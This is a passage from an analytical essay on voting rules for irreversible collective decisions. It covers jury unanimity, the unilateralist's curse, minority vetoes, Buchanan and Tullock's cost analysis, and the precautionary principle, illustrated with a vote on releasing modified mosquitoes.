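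Even a unanimous vote leaves the odds that the mosquitoes are safe below 19 to 1, because those odds depend on the trial. If a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the assembly needs odds of 100 to 1, so no majority would be large enough. A vote could justify a release only if the chance of a misleading trial were below 1 in 101.

Getting independent evidence helps more than raising the threshold. Suppose the assembly splits into two large panels, and each relies on a separate trial with a 5% chance of being misleading. If both panels approve by a clear majority, the odds of safety are about 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. This figure holds only if the trials don't share a flaw, so using different laboratories and methods would help. Waiting for a second trial is also the clearest way to get the option value of delay.

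Theorists have tried to rescue the jury theorem by requiring independence only after taking common causes into account. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that once the analysis separates the cases in which a witness lied or a test failed, voters in those cases are probably wrong more often than right, which violates the theorem's other assumption. It concludes that larger groups can still be more reliable under realistic assumptions, but that the promise of near-certainty is untenable.

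### Why unanimity can convict the innocent

Unanimity seems to be the safest rule for an irreversible decision. If 12 independent jurors are each right 70% of the time and vote according to their own view of the evidence, they will unanimously convict about one in two million innocent defendants.

But jurors may not vote that way. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the outcome only if the other 11 all vote guilty. A juror who leans towards innocence may reason that 11 people are unlikely to be wrong, and so vote guilty too. If every juror reasons like this, the 11 guilty votes are much weaker evidence than they appear.

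In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) worked out what happens when all jurors take this into account. In their equilibrium, jurors whose own evidence points to guilt vote guilty, and those whose evidence points to innocence sometimes vote guilty too. Suppose again that each of the 12 is right 70% of the time, that half of defendants are guilty, and that jurors regard the two mistakes as equally bad. A juror whose evidence points to innocence then votes guilty 82% of the time.

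| Rule for a jury of 12 | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest votes | About 1 in 2 million | 99% |
| Unanimity, strategic votes | 21% | 48% |
| Seven votes to convict | 4% | 12% |

When conviction requires seven votes, jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence, and wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are both rarer than when jurors vote strategically under unanimity. A bigger jury does not protect innocent defendants in this model. Under unanimity, a jury of three convicts 14% of them and a jury of six convicts 19%.

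The effect is much smaller when the jurors are cautious. If they think that convicting an innocent person is 100 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, they vote guilty against their own evidence only 24% of the time, and convict about one in 8,000 innocent defendants. The danger is greatest when the rule is much stricter than the voters think it should be, because they have the most reason to vote against their own evidence.

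Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They varied the size of the jury (three or six), the number of votes needed to convict (a majority or all), and whether jurors could deliberate first. Each subject saw a ball drawn from a hidden jar, and its colour correctly indicated "guilt" or "innocence" 70% of the time. When conviction required a unanimous vote and jurors could not deliberate, between a third and a half of the subjects whose ball indicated innocence still voted to convict. The theory predicts 31% for a jury of three and 65% for a jury of six.

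People did vote strategically, but unanimous juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries did, contrary to the theory's prediction. A partial explanation is that wrongful convictions under unanimity require nearly everyone to vote strategically. If only half of the relevant jurors on a six-person jury do so, the jury convicts about 8% of innocent defendants instead of 19%.

Real jurors also discuss the case, and a split jury usually leads to a mistrial, not an acquittal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds these features to the model and finds general conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence. Under these conditions, unanimity avoids errors better than any other rule. The possibility of a mistrial matters because a lone vote for innocence then sends the case to another jury instead of freeing the defendant.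 This suggests that a strict rule works better in an assembly if a failed vote leads to a new inquiry than if it ends the matter.

The evidence is less clear on how much unanimity encourages people to talk. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* found that stricter rules lead to longer deliberation, but Feddersen told Chen in *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people have thought. Having jurors vote one after another doesn't necessarily help either, since *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that Dekel and Piccione derived the same troubling predictions for that case.

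### Capital juries

In 2016 a Louisiana jury convicted Evangelisto Ramos of murder by ten votes to two. In most other states, two dissenters would have been enough to cause a mistrial. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that state juries must be unanimous to convict anyone of a serious crime. The Court relied on the historical meaning of the right to a jury trial, and its main opinion rejected judging unanimity by its benefits and drawbacks, so the ruling is not evidence that unanimous juries make fewer mistakes.

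The decision covers the verdict but not the choice of sentence. In 2023 Florida reduced the jury vote needed to recommend a death sentence from unanimity to eight out of 12. The jury must still agree unanimously that the defendant is guilty and that at least one aggravating factor makes the crime eligible for the death penalty.

It is odd to lower the threshold for death sentences, because no court can reverse an execution. If new evidence clears a prisoner serving a life sentence, the state can at least release him. If a death sentence has a right answer, the odds start even, and each juror has a 60% chance of finding that answer, then an eight-to-four vote gives odds of only about 5 to 1 that the jury is right, while a unanimous vote gives about 130 to 1. With jurors who are right 80% of the time, eight to four would give 256 to 1, so the case against Florida's rule depends on how reliable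 juries are.

Even those odds are too generous, since all 12 jurors hear the same witnesses and lawyers. The theorem may not even apply to death sentences, because it covers only questions that have a correct answer independent of the vote. Whether the defendant killed someone is such a question, but whether he deserves to die for it may not be. A juror who votes for life may be expressing a moral objection that no further evidence would change.

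### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

Some irreversible decisions happen without a vote. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine that 20 countries can each cool the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the other believes the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. Even if all 20 want what is best for the world, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be far too optimistic.

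When each of several actors can act alone, the chance that someone takes a harmful step grows with the number of actors. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of *N* actors independently has probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, the probability that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With five actors who are each wrong 10% of the time, that probability is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. The rabbits became a pest that destroyed large areas of farmland. Another of their examples is mosquitoes that scientists have altered to stop malaria, since a single group could release them.

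The same arithmetic applies to a veto. If a good step needs the agreement of five actors, and each wrongly judges such a step to be harmful 10% of the time, at least one will block it in 41% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They accept that many vetoes reflect national interests, but say some may come from honest disagreement about what would be best.

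| Votes needed out of five | Harmful step taken | Good step blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority vote mostly solves both problems, which is why Bostrom and colleagues include it among their proposed remedies. When a harmful step is 100 times as bad as a missed opportunity, though, requiring four votes out of five is better, and unanimity is again too strict. The formula for the lead gives the same answer, since ln 100 / ln 9 is 2.1 and the smallest possible lead above that is three, or four votes to one.

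Repeated votes can bring the curse back, because supporters of an irreversible step need to win only once. Suppose the five actors vote on a harmful step every year for ten years, and their errors are independent of each other and from year to year. The chance that they approve it at least once is about 8% under a simple majority, compared with 0.5% if four votes are needed. Their errors probably wouldn't be fully independent from year to year, so the true difference would be smaller. Still, the possibility of repeated votes is a reason for a higher threshold, especially for irreversible decisions.

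Who gets to vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among only those able to take the step may favour taking it, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have developed the ability. A simple majority can be unsafe when voters lean towards approval in this way.

### Do rational actors avoid the curse?

The unilateralist's curse assumes that each actor follows their own judgment. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that rational actors would not do this. A scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery should realise that the choice matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others have probably concluded that publication is harmful, which is a reason to hold back. Strategic jurors reason the same way under a unanimity rule.

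Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the benefits of a step and the errors in judging them both vary with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. If two actors could each take the step, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four could, at least 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice, since actors may not know how many others could act.

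The adjustment also leaves many mistakes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers 15 scientists who are each right 75% of the time and regard both mistakes as equally bad. If they all follow their own judgment, at least one will publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. In the rational equilibrium, each scientist who favours publication goes ahead only about 15% of the time, but the group publishes a harmful paper in about 43% of cases and fails to publish a beneficial one in about 18%. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time in either direction. The objection therefore shows that the curse is less severe, but it also strengthens the argument for a vote.

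The same article cites evidence on how far people adjust. In a study of federal auctions, Hendricks and colleagues found that firms allowed impressively well for the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder to have overestimated the prize's value. Firms that bid in many auctions can learn from overpaying, whereas someone who releases a new organism may not get a second attempt.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on, even if it may have side effects, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Markets also benefit from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society has not yet built such protections, and names three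 areas: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He says future AI belongs to all three.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought it wrong to leak them, so a vote among those people would have kept them secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful acts of defiance may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a vote among a wider group might have supported Ellsberg. The second reply is more convincing, since officials with security clearances had the same information and a common interest in secrecy.

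Shared errors also limit the benefits of voting among five powerful actors. If all five rely on the same study, and there is a 10% chance that it misleads them, there is a 10% chance that they will all be wrong, whether the rule requires one vote, three or five.

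## Does a minority that could lose everything have a claim to a veto?

Jurors who disagree about the evidence all want the correct verdict, but in many political disputes people want different outcomes. Suppose the members of the mosquito assembly agree on exactly what a release would do, but disagree about whether to allow it because some would gain and others would lose. More evidence would not bring them together. The size of each person's gain or loss matters, and an ordinary vote does not record it.

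If a release would benefit 60 of 100 voters by 1 unit each and harm the other 40 by 2 units each, a simple majority would approve it, even though the losses total 80 and the gains only 60. If 99 voters would instead gain 10 units each and one would lose 1, a unanimity rule would let that one voter block a release worth 990 units to the others. Buchanan and Tullock's *Simple Majority Voting* criticizes the first kind of mistake, in which a passionate opponent's vote counts for no more than that of a supporter who barely cares.

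If each loser loses *r* times as much as each winner gains, the gains outweigh the losses when the winners' share of the vote is above *r*/(1 + *r*). This threshold is one-half when *r* is 1, two-thirds when it is 2, and nine-tenths when it is 9. So a two-thirds rule is exactly right when losers lose twice as much as winners gain. It gives the right result in both cases above, but if 60 people would gain 10 each and 40 would lose 1 each, it blocks a gain of 600 to prevent a loss of 40.

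### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

The classic economic argument for high thresholds is in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They ask which rule a person would choose before knowing which side they will be on in later votes. That person faces two kinds of cost.

External costs are the losses a person suffers from other people's decisions. They are highest when any one member can act for the whole group. If any resident could order repairs to their own street at the town's expense, the town would spend far too much on roads. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity because nobody would agree to a decision that harms them.

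Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. Buchanan and Tullock observe in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if these were the only costs. Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. When fewer votes are needed, the others can replace a member who demands too much with someone more reasonable, but unanimity makes everyone's consent essential, so each member can hold out for the whole benefit of the deal. The one loser in the second case could demand almost 990 in return for agreeing.

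The best rule is the one that minimises the sum of the two costs. As an illustration, let *t* be the share of people who must agree. Suppose external costs are *L*(1 − *t*) and decision costs are *c*/(1 − *t*), which grow without limit as *t* approaches 1. The sum is lowest when

1 − *t* = √(*c*/*L*)

If *c* is 1, the best threshold is 50% when *L* is 4, 90% when *L* is 100, and 99% when *L* is 10,000. A larger possible loss therefore moves the best threshold towards unanimity, but slowly, and no finite loss makes unanimity the best rule. This result depends on the shapes of the two curves. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) considers other shapes, for which the best rule can be unanimity or no collective action at all.

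Buchanan and Tullock treat very severe losses separately. When a vote could take away people's property or other basic rights, external costs stay high under almost every voting rule and fall only when the rule is close to unanimity. Someone facing such a loss may prefer no collective decision at all unless nearly everyone has to agree. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning, where a board may need the consent of almost all the neighbouring owners to change the permitted use of a plot.

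### Losses that money cannot make good

Winners can sometimes buy the losers' consent. In the second case, the 99 winners could pay the loser 2 out of their 990, and everyone would then vote yes. In the first case, the winners would have to pay at least 80 but would gain only 60, so no deal is possible and the proposal fails. If payments are allowed and bargaining is costless, a unanimity rule gives the right result in both cases. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Rule of Unanimity* therefore treats the unanimity test and the compensation test as identical.

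Paying the losers for their consent works only if they would accept some amount. Someone who expects to die from a release probably would not, and a unanimity rule would then prohibit the release. The winners also can't reliably tell whether a person who refuses every offer is sincere or holding out for more, so a veto that protects sincere objectors also rewards pretence. Bargaining can fail even when nobody is pretending. According to *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003), when bargaining is costly, a proposal can fail under unanimity even though every member favours it in principle.

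A fatal loss undermines another part of Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning. Their voter accepts losing some votes because many more will follow, and expects to win some of those. Someone who loses everything in the first vote can't make up the loss in later ones. This is a good reason to set a higher bar for that vote than for the rest.

Protecting such a minority may not require a threshold close to unanimity. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, simulated 100 voters in three groups, one of which tended to gain from a proposal, one to lose and one to come out about even. When the gaining and losing groups were the same size, a typical voter's expected loss fell sharply between thresholds of 45 and 55 votes and was close to zero above that. Members of the losing group had larger expected losses, but these approached zero at about the same threshold. Proposals that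 split the voters evenly hardly ever get 60 votes, so requiring all 100 adds very little protection beyond that.

Raising the voting threshold can even make the losers worse off. Dougherty and colleagues also modelled groups that keep revising a proposal until it passes. If each revision helps some people at the expense of others, a low threshold may let an early and fairly harmless version pass, while an intermediate one may block that version and let through a later one that does more damage to the excluded group.

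### Counting both mistakes

Buchanan and Tullock count good proposals that fail, but only as part of the cost of bargaining. Guttman reconsidered their argument in *Unanimity and majority rule* (1998). Dougherty and colleagues report that he proposed judging voting rules by the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they pay. By this standard, blocking the 99 and overriding the 40 are the same kind of mistake.

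A simple majority makes the fewest mistakes in total when gains and losses are symmetrical, meaning that the size of a person's stake is unrelated to how they vote. If 51 people vote yes and 49 vote no, the yes side probably has slightly more at stake in total, because it has more voters and the average stake is the same on both sides. Approval is therefore more likely to be right than wrong, and any higher threshold would reject some proposals that are probably good.

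In the 60-to-40 case, each loser has twice as much at stake as each winner. Anyone who wants a supermajority to protect losers has to show that a whole class of decisions looks like this. That is plausible when a step could kill some people and make others slightly richer, but it isn't true of all irreversible decisions. When a release saves lives in one district and kills off a popular sport fish in another, the winners have more at stake than the losers.

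### Power in proportion to stakes

Changing the number of votes each person has would address unequal stakes more directly than changing the threshold. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that each person's power in any decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A stake is the difference the options make to a person's interests, which they understand as human flourishing and not just money. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to give someone a stake in it.

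If each of the 40 losers has two votes, the first release fails by 80 to 60. If each of the 99 winners has ten votes, the second passes by 990 to 1. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people have votes in proportion to their stakes and vote according to their interests, the side with more at stake always wins, because the votes for and against are then proportional to the total gain and the total loss. The method can also give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off.

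Under this principle, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey think is true of most national elections. They point out that unequal power is already common. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, towns decide local matters, and individuals have full control over their own thoughts because nobody else has a stake in them. Azrieli's *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* studies how much welfare a group loses by giving equal votes to people with unequal stakes.

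Under this principle, a minority can block a proposal if its stakes are at least as large as everyone else's combined. Suppose that in a group of 100, everyone outside the minority would gain 1. A minority of 40 can then block the proposal if each member would lose at least 1.5, a minority of ten if each would lose at least 9, and a single person only if they would lose at least 99. Someone who would lose everything could well pass that test if the others would gain little. But the claim depends on how much the others would gain, so it is weaker than a right to a veto.

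Now suppose that a release might kill everyone, both the 60 who vote yes and the 40 who vote no. If the possible benefits are equal too, everyone has the same stake, so everyone gets one vote and a simple majority decides. The two groups differ in how they judge the risk or how willing they are to take it, but the proportionality principle doesn't give anyone extra power for either reason.

The result changes if only some of those who bear the risk receive the benefits. Suppose the release has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a death counts as a loss of 100, so each person has an expected loss of 1. Sixty people expect benefits worth 1.5 each, and the other 40 expect none. The 60 each have a net gain of 0.5, or 30 in total, while the 40 each lose 1, or 40 in total. A simple majority would approve the release, but a vote weighted by stakes would reject it. The 40 can reasonably complain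 that the others want them to risk their lives for someone else's benefit.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also hold that everyone with a stake should have some power. A decision that could kill people everywhere would then need votes from people everywhere, and they think the principle calls for some kind of world government. Future generations also have stakes, so they would need trustees.

Stakes are hard to measure, partly because people have an incentive to exaggerate their losses. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a general theory of justice to determine the stakes, since a measure that ignored justice could make the principle work against justice. Whoever applied the theory to each decision would still have a great deal of power over the result. They offer the principle as a guideline, and it seems more useful for spotting large inequalities than for calculating exact voting weights.

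### Vetoes for groups

A constitution can avoid measuring stakes by giving certain groups a veto in advance. John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice-president, defended this idea in the 1840s and called it the concurrent majority. The government would act only if a majority within each major interest or section of the country approved. Calhoun thought the equal representation of states in the Senate partly achieved this. While there were as many slave states as free ones, Southern senators could block laws that threatened slavery.

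Calhoun designed his group veto to protect slavery. Enslaved people made up more than half of South Carolina's population, but he did not count them among the interests whose consent the government needed. They had already lost almost everything under the status quo, which the veto helped preserve. A group veto protects only the groups that the constitution recognises, and only from change.

The problem that Calhoun exploited is nevertheless real. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp class, racial or religious divisions in which one bloc can expect to keep winning. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), the political scientist Arend Lijphart recommended that the leaders of each community in a divided society govern together, with a mutual veto that lets each community block decisions that affect its vital interests. He expected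 groups to use the veto sparingly, because others could retaliate with their own vetoes and because having a veto makes a group feel safer.

Those restraints work best when the groups must keep dealing with each other over many issues of similar importance. They are weaker when one irreversible decision matters more than all the later ones together, since a group may then accept any amount of retaliation to get its way.

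### McGann's case for the simple majority

In *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, McGann (2004) argues that minorities don't need higher thresholds. He says a simple majority protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule because it makes bad outcomes easiest to overturn.

If you had to choose a voting rule without knowing what your interests would be, and wanted to limit the worst that could happen to you, you should most fear a terrible outcome that you couldn't overturn. To overturn it in an assembly of 100, you would need 50 allies under a simple majority, 66 under a two-thirds rule and 99 under unanimity, including everyone who benefits from the outcome. Any outcome you could overturn under a higher threshold, you could also overturn under a lower one. Raising the threshold can therefore add to the outcomes you might be stuck with but never remove any, so the worst of them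 can get worse but not better. A threshold below half would let contradictory proposals pass, so a simple majority is the lowest workable one.

A higher voting threshold can also take power away from a small minority. Suppose eight people negotiating a budget are split into groups of three, three and two, and each group wants something different. If five votes are enough, any two groups can pass a budget, so the pair has as much bargaining power as either larger group. If six are needed, the two larger groups must agree with each other and never need the pair.

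McGann sees the instability of majority rule as an advantage. When there are several issues or options, an excluded group can usually split the winning coalition by offering some of its members a better deal. Nobody has to lose permanently, and the winners have a reason to be generous before someone breaks up their coalition. A minority that cares intensely about one issue can also trade its votes on others. Buchanan and Tullock, who otherwise favor unanimity much more than McGann does, similarly say that a national referendum might deny Southern Democrats free radio time, but Congress never would, because members defending them would offer support on other bills in return.

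The argument is weaker when coalitions don't shift. Abizadeh objects in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that the majoritarian view fails to explain the inequality that persistent minorities face. If the same 60 people outvote the same 40 on every issue, the 40 gain little from their freedom to look for allies.

Irreversibility is a more serious problem for McGann's proof. No coalition can overturn an irreversible outcome, so everyone could be stuck with it under any voting rule. If it is also the worst possible outcome, then the worst that anyone could be stuck with is the same whether a decision needs 51 votes or 100. In that case, the proof gives no reason to prefer a simple majority.

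A minority facing an irreversible loss needs to be able to prevent it, and a supermajority rule makes that easier. Suppose 40 of 100 members oppose a release. Under a simple majority they need ten more votes to stop it, and under a two-thirds rule they need none. If the release were reversible and had already happened, they would need 11 more votes to end it under a simple majority and 27 under a two-thirds rule. McGann's argument relies on the second comparison, which doesn't apply to a release that nobody can recall.

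Shifting majorities also become dangerous, because they keep moving from one outcome to another until they reach one they can't leave. The minority can still trade votes to prevent this, but it has to succeed every time.

None of this helps a minority that needs the assembly to act. If 30 members come from districts where malaria is killing people, they need 21 more votes to approve a release under a simple majority and 37 more under a two-thirds rule. McGann's conclusion therefore holds up well when the danger comes from the default, but fails when it comes from the proposal.

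### Which minorities?

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) argue that majorities should be able to win elections and pass ordinary laws, but not to take away individual liberties or rig the democratic process. They allow that a minority veto could be justified if it protected fundamental rights or democracy, but reject one that merely lets a party block bills it dislikes.

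Vetoes often go to powerful minorities rather than vulnerable ones. Outgoing dictators and their allies can demand special protection in return for stepping aside, because they can threaten to derail a transition to democracy. In Thailand in 2023, a coalition with 312 of the 500 elected seats couldn't install its candidate as prime minister, because 250 senators appointed by the military also had a vote. People who stand to lose everything rarely have that kind of leverage, so a group's success in obtaining a veto is poor evidence that it needed one.

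Levitsky and Ziblatt's evidence gives McGann some support. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden are among the world's most majoritarian democracies, and in 2024 they scored between 97 and 100 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of political rights and civil liberties. But these countries are also rich and fairly equal, and Levitsky and Ziblatt say that European democracies like these have strong constitutional rights, independent courts and relatively high barriers to constitutional change. Their success therefore supports using simple majorities for ordinary laws much more than it supports using them for everything.

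An irreversible decision that could kill a large part of the population seems to be among the matters that Levitsky and Ziblatt would not let a majority decide, since the people killed would lose their liberties and their votes. But this argument is hard to limit, because laws on speed limits, hospital budgets and air pollution also determine who lives and who dies, and they are plainly ordinary legislation.

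### A veto for everyone at risk

If anyone whom a decision exposes to a risk of death could veto it, drivers would need the consent of every pedestrian on their route, and airlines the consent of everyone under a flight path. Suppose a power station exposes a million people to a tiny risk, and each of them independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is about 1 in 22,000, so the project would almost certainly be vetoed even if almost everyone welcomed it.

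People put up with most such risks because they also create them and benefit from them, as pedestrians do when they drive. Buchanan and Tullock's voter reasons similarly, accepting some losses in return for gains elsewhere. This reasoning doesn't apply when one group always bears the risk and another benefits, as when villagers live below a dam that supplies a distant city. The villagers have a much stronger claim to a veto than the pedestrian does, especially if no payment could make up for what they might lose.

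In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) propose a majority vote in which any member can also veto. A villager who only doubts the engineers' figures can vote no without vetoing the dam, while one who expects to be harmed can veto it. They find that this combines the advantages of majority rule and unanimity for groups that want change only when nobody is worse off. The rule makes better use of what members know than unanimity does, but a single person who would lose 1 can still block a gain of 990.

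No ballot design can give a veto to everyone at risk when refusing is also dangerous. If everyone at risk had a veto, people who would die of malaria without the mosquitoes could block a decision not to release them, and people who fear the mosquitoes could block the release. The assembly has to either release them or not, so a universal veto can produce a decision only if it ignores the people who will die without the release.

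## Does precaution favour the side that says no?

Precaution supports a higher bar for approval only if refusing is safer than approving. Supermajorities and vetoes are often defended as the cautious course when a mistake would be permanent, but people who would die of malaria if the mosquitoes were not released can appeal to caution too.

### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They declared that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

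This is a weak version of the principle. It removes one excuse for doing nothing, but a government can still decline to act for other reasons, such as cost. Strong versions treat uncertainty as a reason to take precautions. In *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Risk*, Vermeule describes the strictest form, in which society rejects new technologies and policies until someone shows that they are safe. Drug licensing works roughly like this, because a new drug has to pass safety tests before its manufacturer can sell it.

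Neither version always favours the side that says no. Suppose a pesticide already on sale may be wiping out a species of bee, and 60 of 100 legislators vote to ban it. Principle 15 supports the 60, because the ban is the precaution, but a two-thirds rule would defeat them. Strong precaution can also favour extensive action. One of Vermeule's examples is the Bush administration's "one percent" doctrine, which called for countermeasures against even a tiny risk of terrorism.

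Sunstein (2003) gives the principle's catchphrase as "better safe than sorry". His main objection, which Vermeule quotes from a later book, is that the principle "forbids the very steps it requires", because there are risks on all sides. Under a strong version, the assembly could neither release the mosquitoes nor refuse to, since nobody has shown that either choice is safe.

### When to prepare for the worst

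One solution is to specify when the worst case should decide. Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), takes his conditions from John Rawls's discussion of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The other options must have possible outcomes that they can hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

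An experiment that might start a pandemic and would at best satisfy someone's curiosity could meet all of these conditions. The mosquito release probably doesn't, because the lives it might save are a substantial benefit and people in malarial districts can hardly accept the outcome of refusing it.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds a consistency requirement, which says that the version of the principle used to support a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. The version "do not risk irreversible loss of life" supports refusing the release, because the release might kill people, but it also rules out refusing, because malaria will kill people. It therefore can't justify a ban on the release, though "do not risk human extinction" could, if a release could plausibly cause extinction and malaria could not. Steel also asks for efficiency, which means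 preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test. That might favour a trial on a remote island over a ban.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) separates two principles. If a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an option to prevent it later. If a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. As with the official's decision about the mosquitoes, buying the option makes sense only if the information gained is worth more than what is lost by the delay.

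It is also unclear why the worst case should get extra weight. People might dislike unknown probabilities, or be averse to risk and so care more about bad outcomes even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and shows how to support versions that give the worst case extra weight but not all the weight. If so, two members of the assembly could agree on every fact and probability and still vote differently, because one is more willing to take risks.

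### From a burden of proof to a number of votes

These principles guide decisions without settling who should make them. Principle 15 is addressed to states. In *The Constitution of Risk*, Vermeule cites the French constitution as one that regulates environmental risk directly. Its precautionary clause requires public authorities, within their existing areas of responsibility, to assess risks and take temporary, proportionate measures when damage might be serious and irreversible. Either a parliament voting by simple majority or a single official could comply.

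The voting rule matters only when members disagree about whether a release meets Gardiner's conditions. An advocate of a supermajority must therefore also show that the more worried members should prevail even when they are outnumbered. The wording of the precautionary principle doesn't establish this. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports the complaint that current formulations are too vague to guide decisions, so members on both sides can usually claim to be following them.

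A burden of proof might fill the gap. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is *N* times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and the probability of guilt is *p*. Convicting has an expected loss of *N*(1 − *p*), and acquitting has an expected loss of *p*. A court should therefore convict only if

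*p* > *N*/(*N* + 1)

Blackstone's ratio, which sets *N* at ten, requires about 91% certainty. Vermeule notes that other writers have put *N* at 100 or more, and that Maimonides took the Bible to imply 1,000 for an execution, which nobody can undo. A ratio of 1,000 would require 99.9% certainty.

Requiring a court to be 91% certain differs from requiring 91% of the vote, because the share of members who vote yes doesn't measure how confident they are. Suppose each of the 100 members thinks there is a 60% chance that the mosquitoes are safe. If the motion asks whether they are probably safe, everyone votes yes, and the release passes even under unanimity, although every member believes there is a 40% chance that it is unsafe. Suppose instead that 60 members are certain that the mosquitoes are safe, the other 40 think there is a 98% chance, and everyone requires 99% before voting yes. The release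 gets 60 votes and fails under a two-thirds rule, although the average estimate is 99.2%.

A more sensible way to connect the two is to have every member apply the 99% standard. Suppose the members are ranked from most to least confident that the release is safe. Under a simple majority, the release passes if the 51st member is at least 99% sure that it is safe. Under a two-thirds rule, the 67th member has to be that sure, so a higher threshold makes the outcome depend on a more worried member. This is a coherent form of precaution, but it counts caution twice, first in the 99% standard and again in the two-thirds rule. The two-thirds rule therefore needs its own justification, such as evidence that the members tend to be overconfident together.

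A supermajority rule also lacks some useful features of a burden of proof. A drug company knows which trials it has to run, but 34 members who block a release need not say what evidence would satisfy them. They might dislike risk more than the others, in which case no trial would change their votes, or they might be voting no to win a concession on something else.

Precaution may not fit on a single scale. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner by describing a set of precautionary practices in navigation and arguing that they can't be ranked as weaker or stronger. A captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout or steer well clear of the rocks, and none of these is simply a stronger version of another. A voting threshold can only be raised or lowered, so it can't determine whether the assembly should run a trial, confine the mosquitoes to an island or breed a variety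 that dies out after a few generations.

### Futile and dangerous safeguards

Constitutions can include precautions against bad government as well as against bad technology. Many Antifederalists, who opposed the US Constitution in the 1780s, wanted to withhold any power that rulers might abuse. Vermeule calls this precautionary constitutionalism. He prefers optimizing constitutionalism, which weighs the risks of acting against the risks of failing to act. Its aim is the best achievable balance of risks, even if that means tolerating some abuse of power to get effective government. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, he sorts the objections to precautions into four kinds. Some of these objections are stronger than others when the loss is irreversible.

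A precaution can be futile when the people it restrains have reasons to ignore it and nobody else has a reason to enforce it. Alexander Hamilton raised this objection to a ban on peacetime armies, noting that insurrections had already forced Pennsylvania and Massachusetts to keep troops. Vermeule sees the same weakness in rules that let presidents use emergency powers only with clear permission from Congress, because judges in a crisis tend to find that permission in an old statute.

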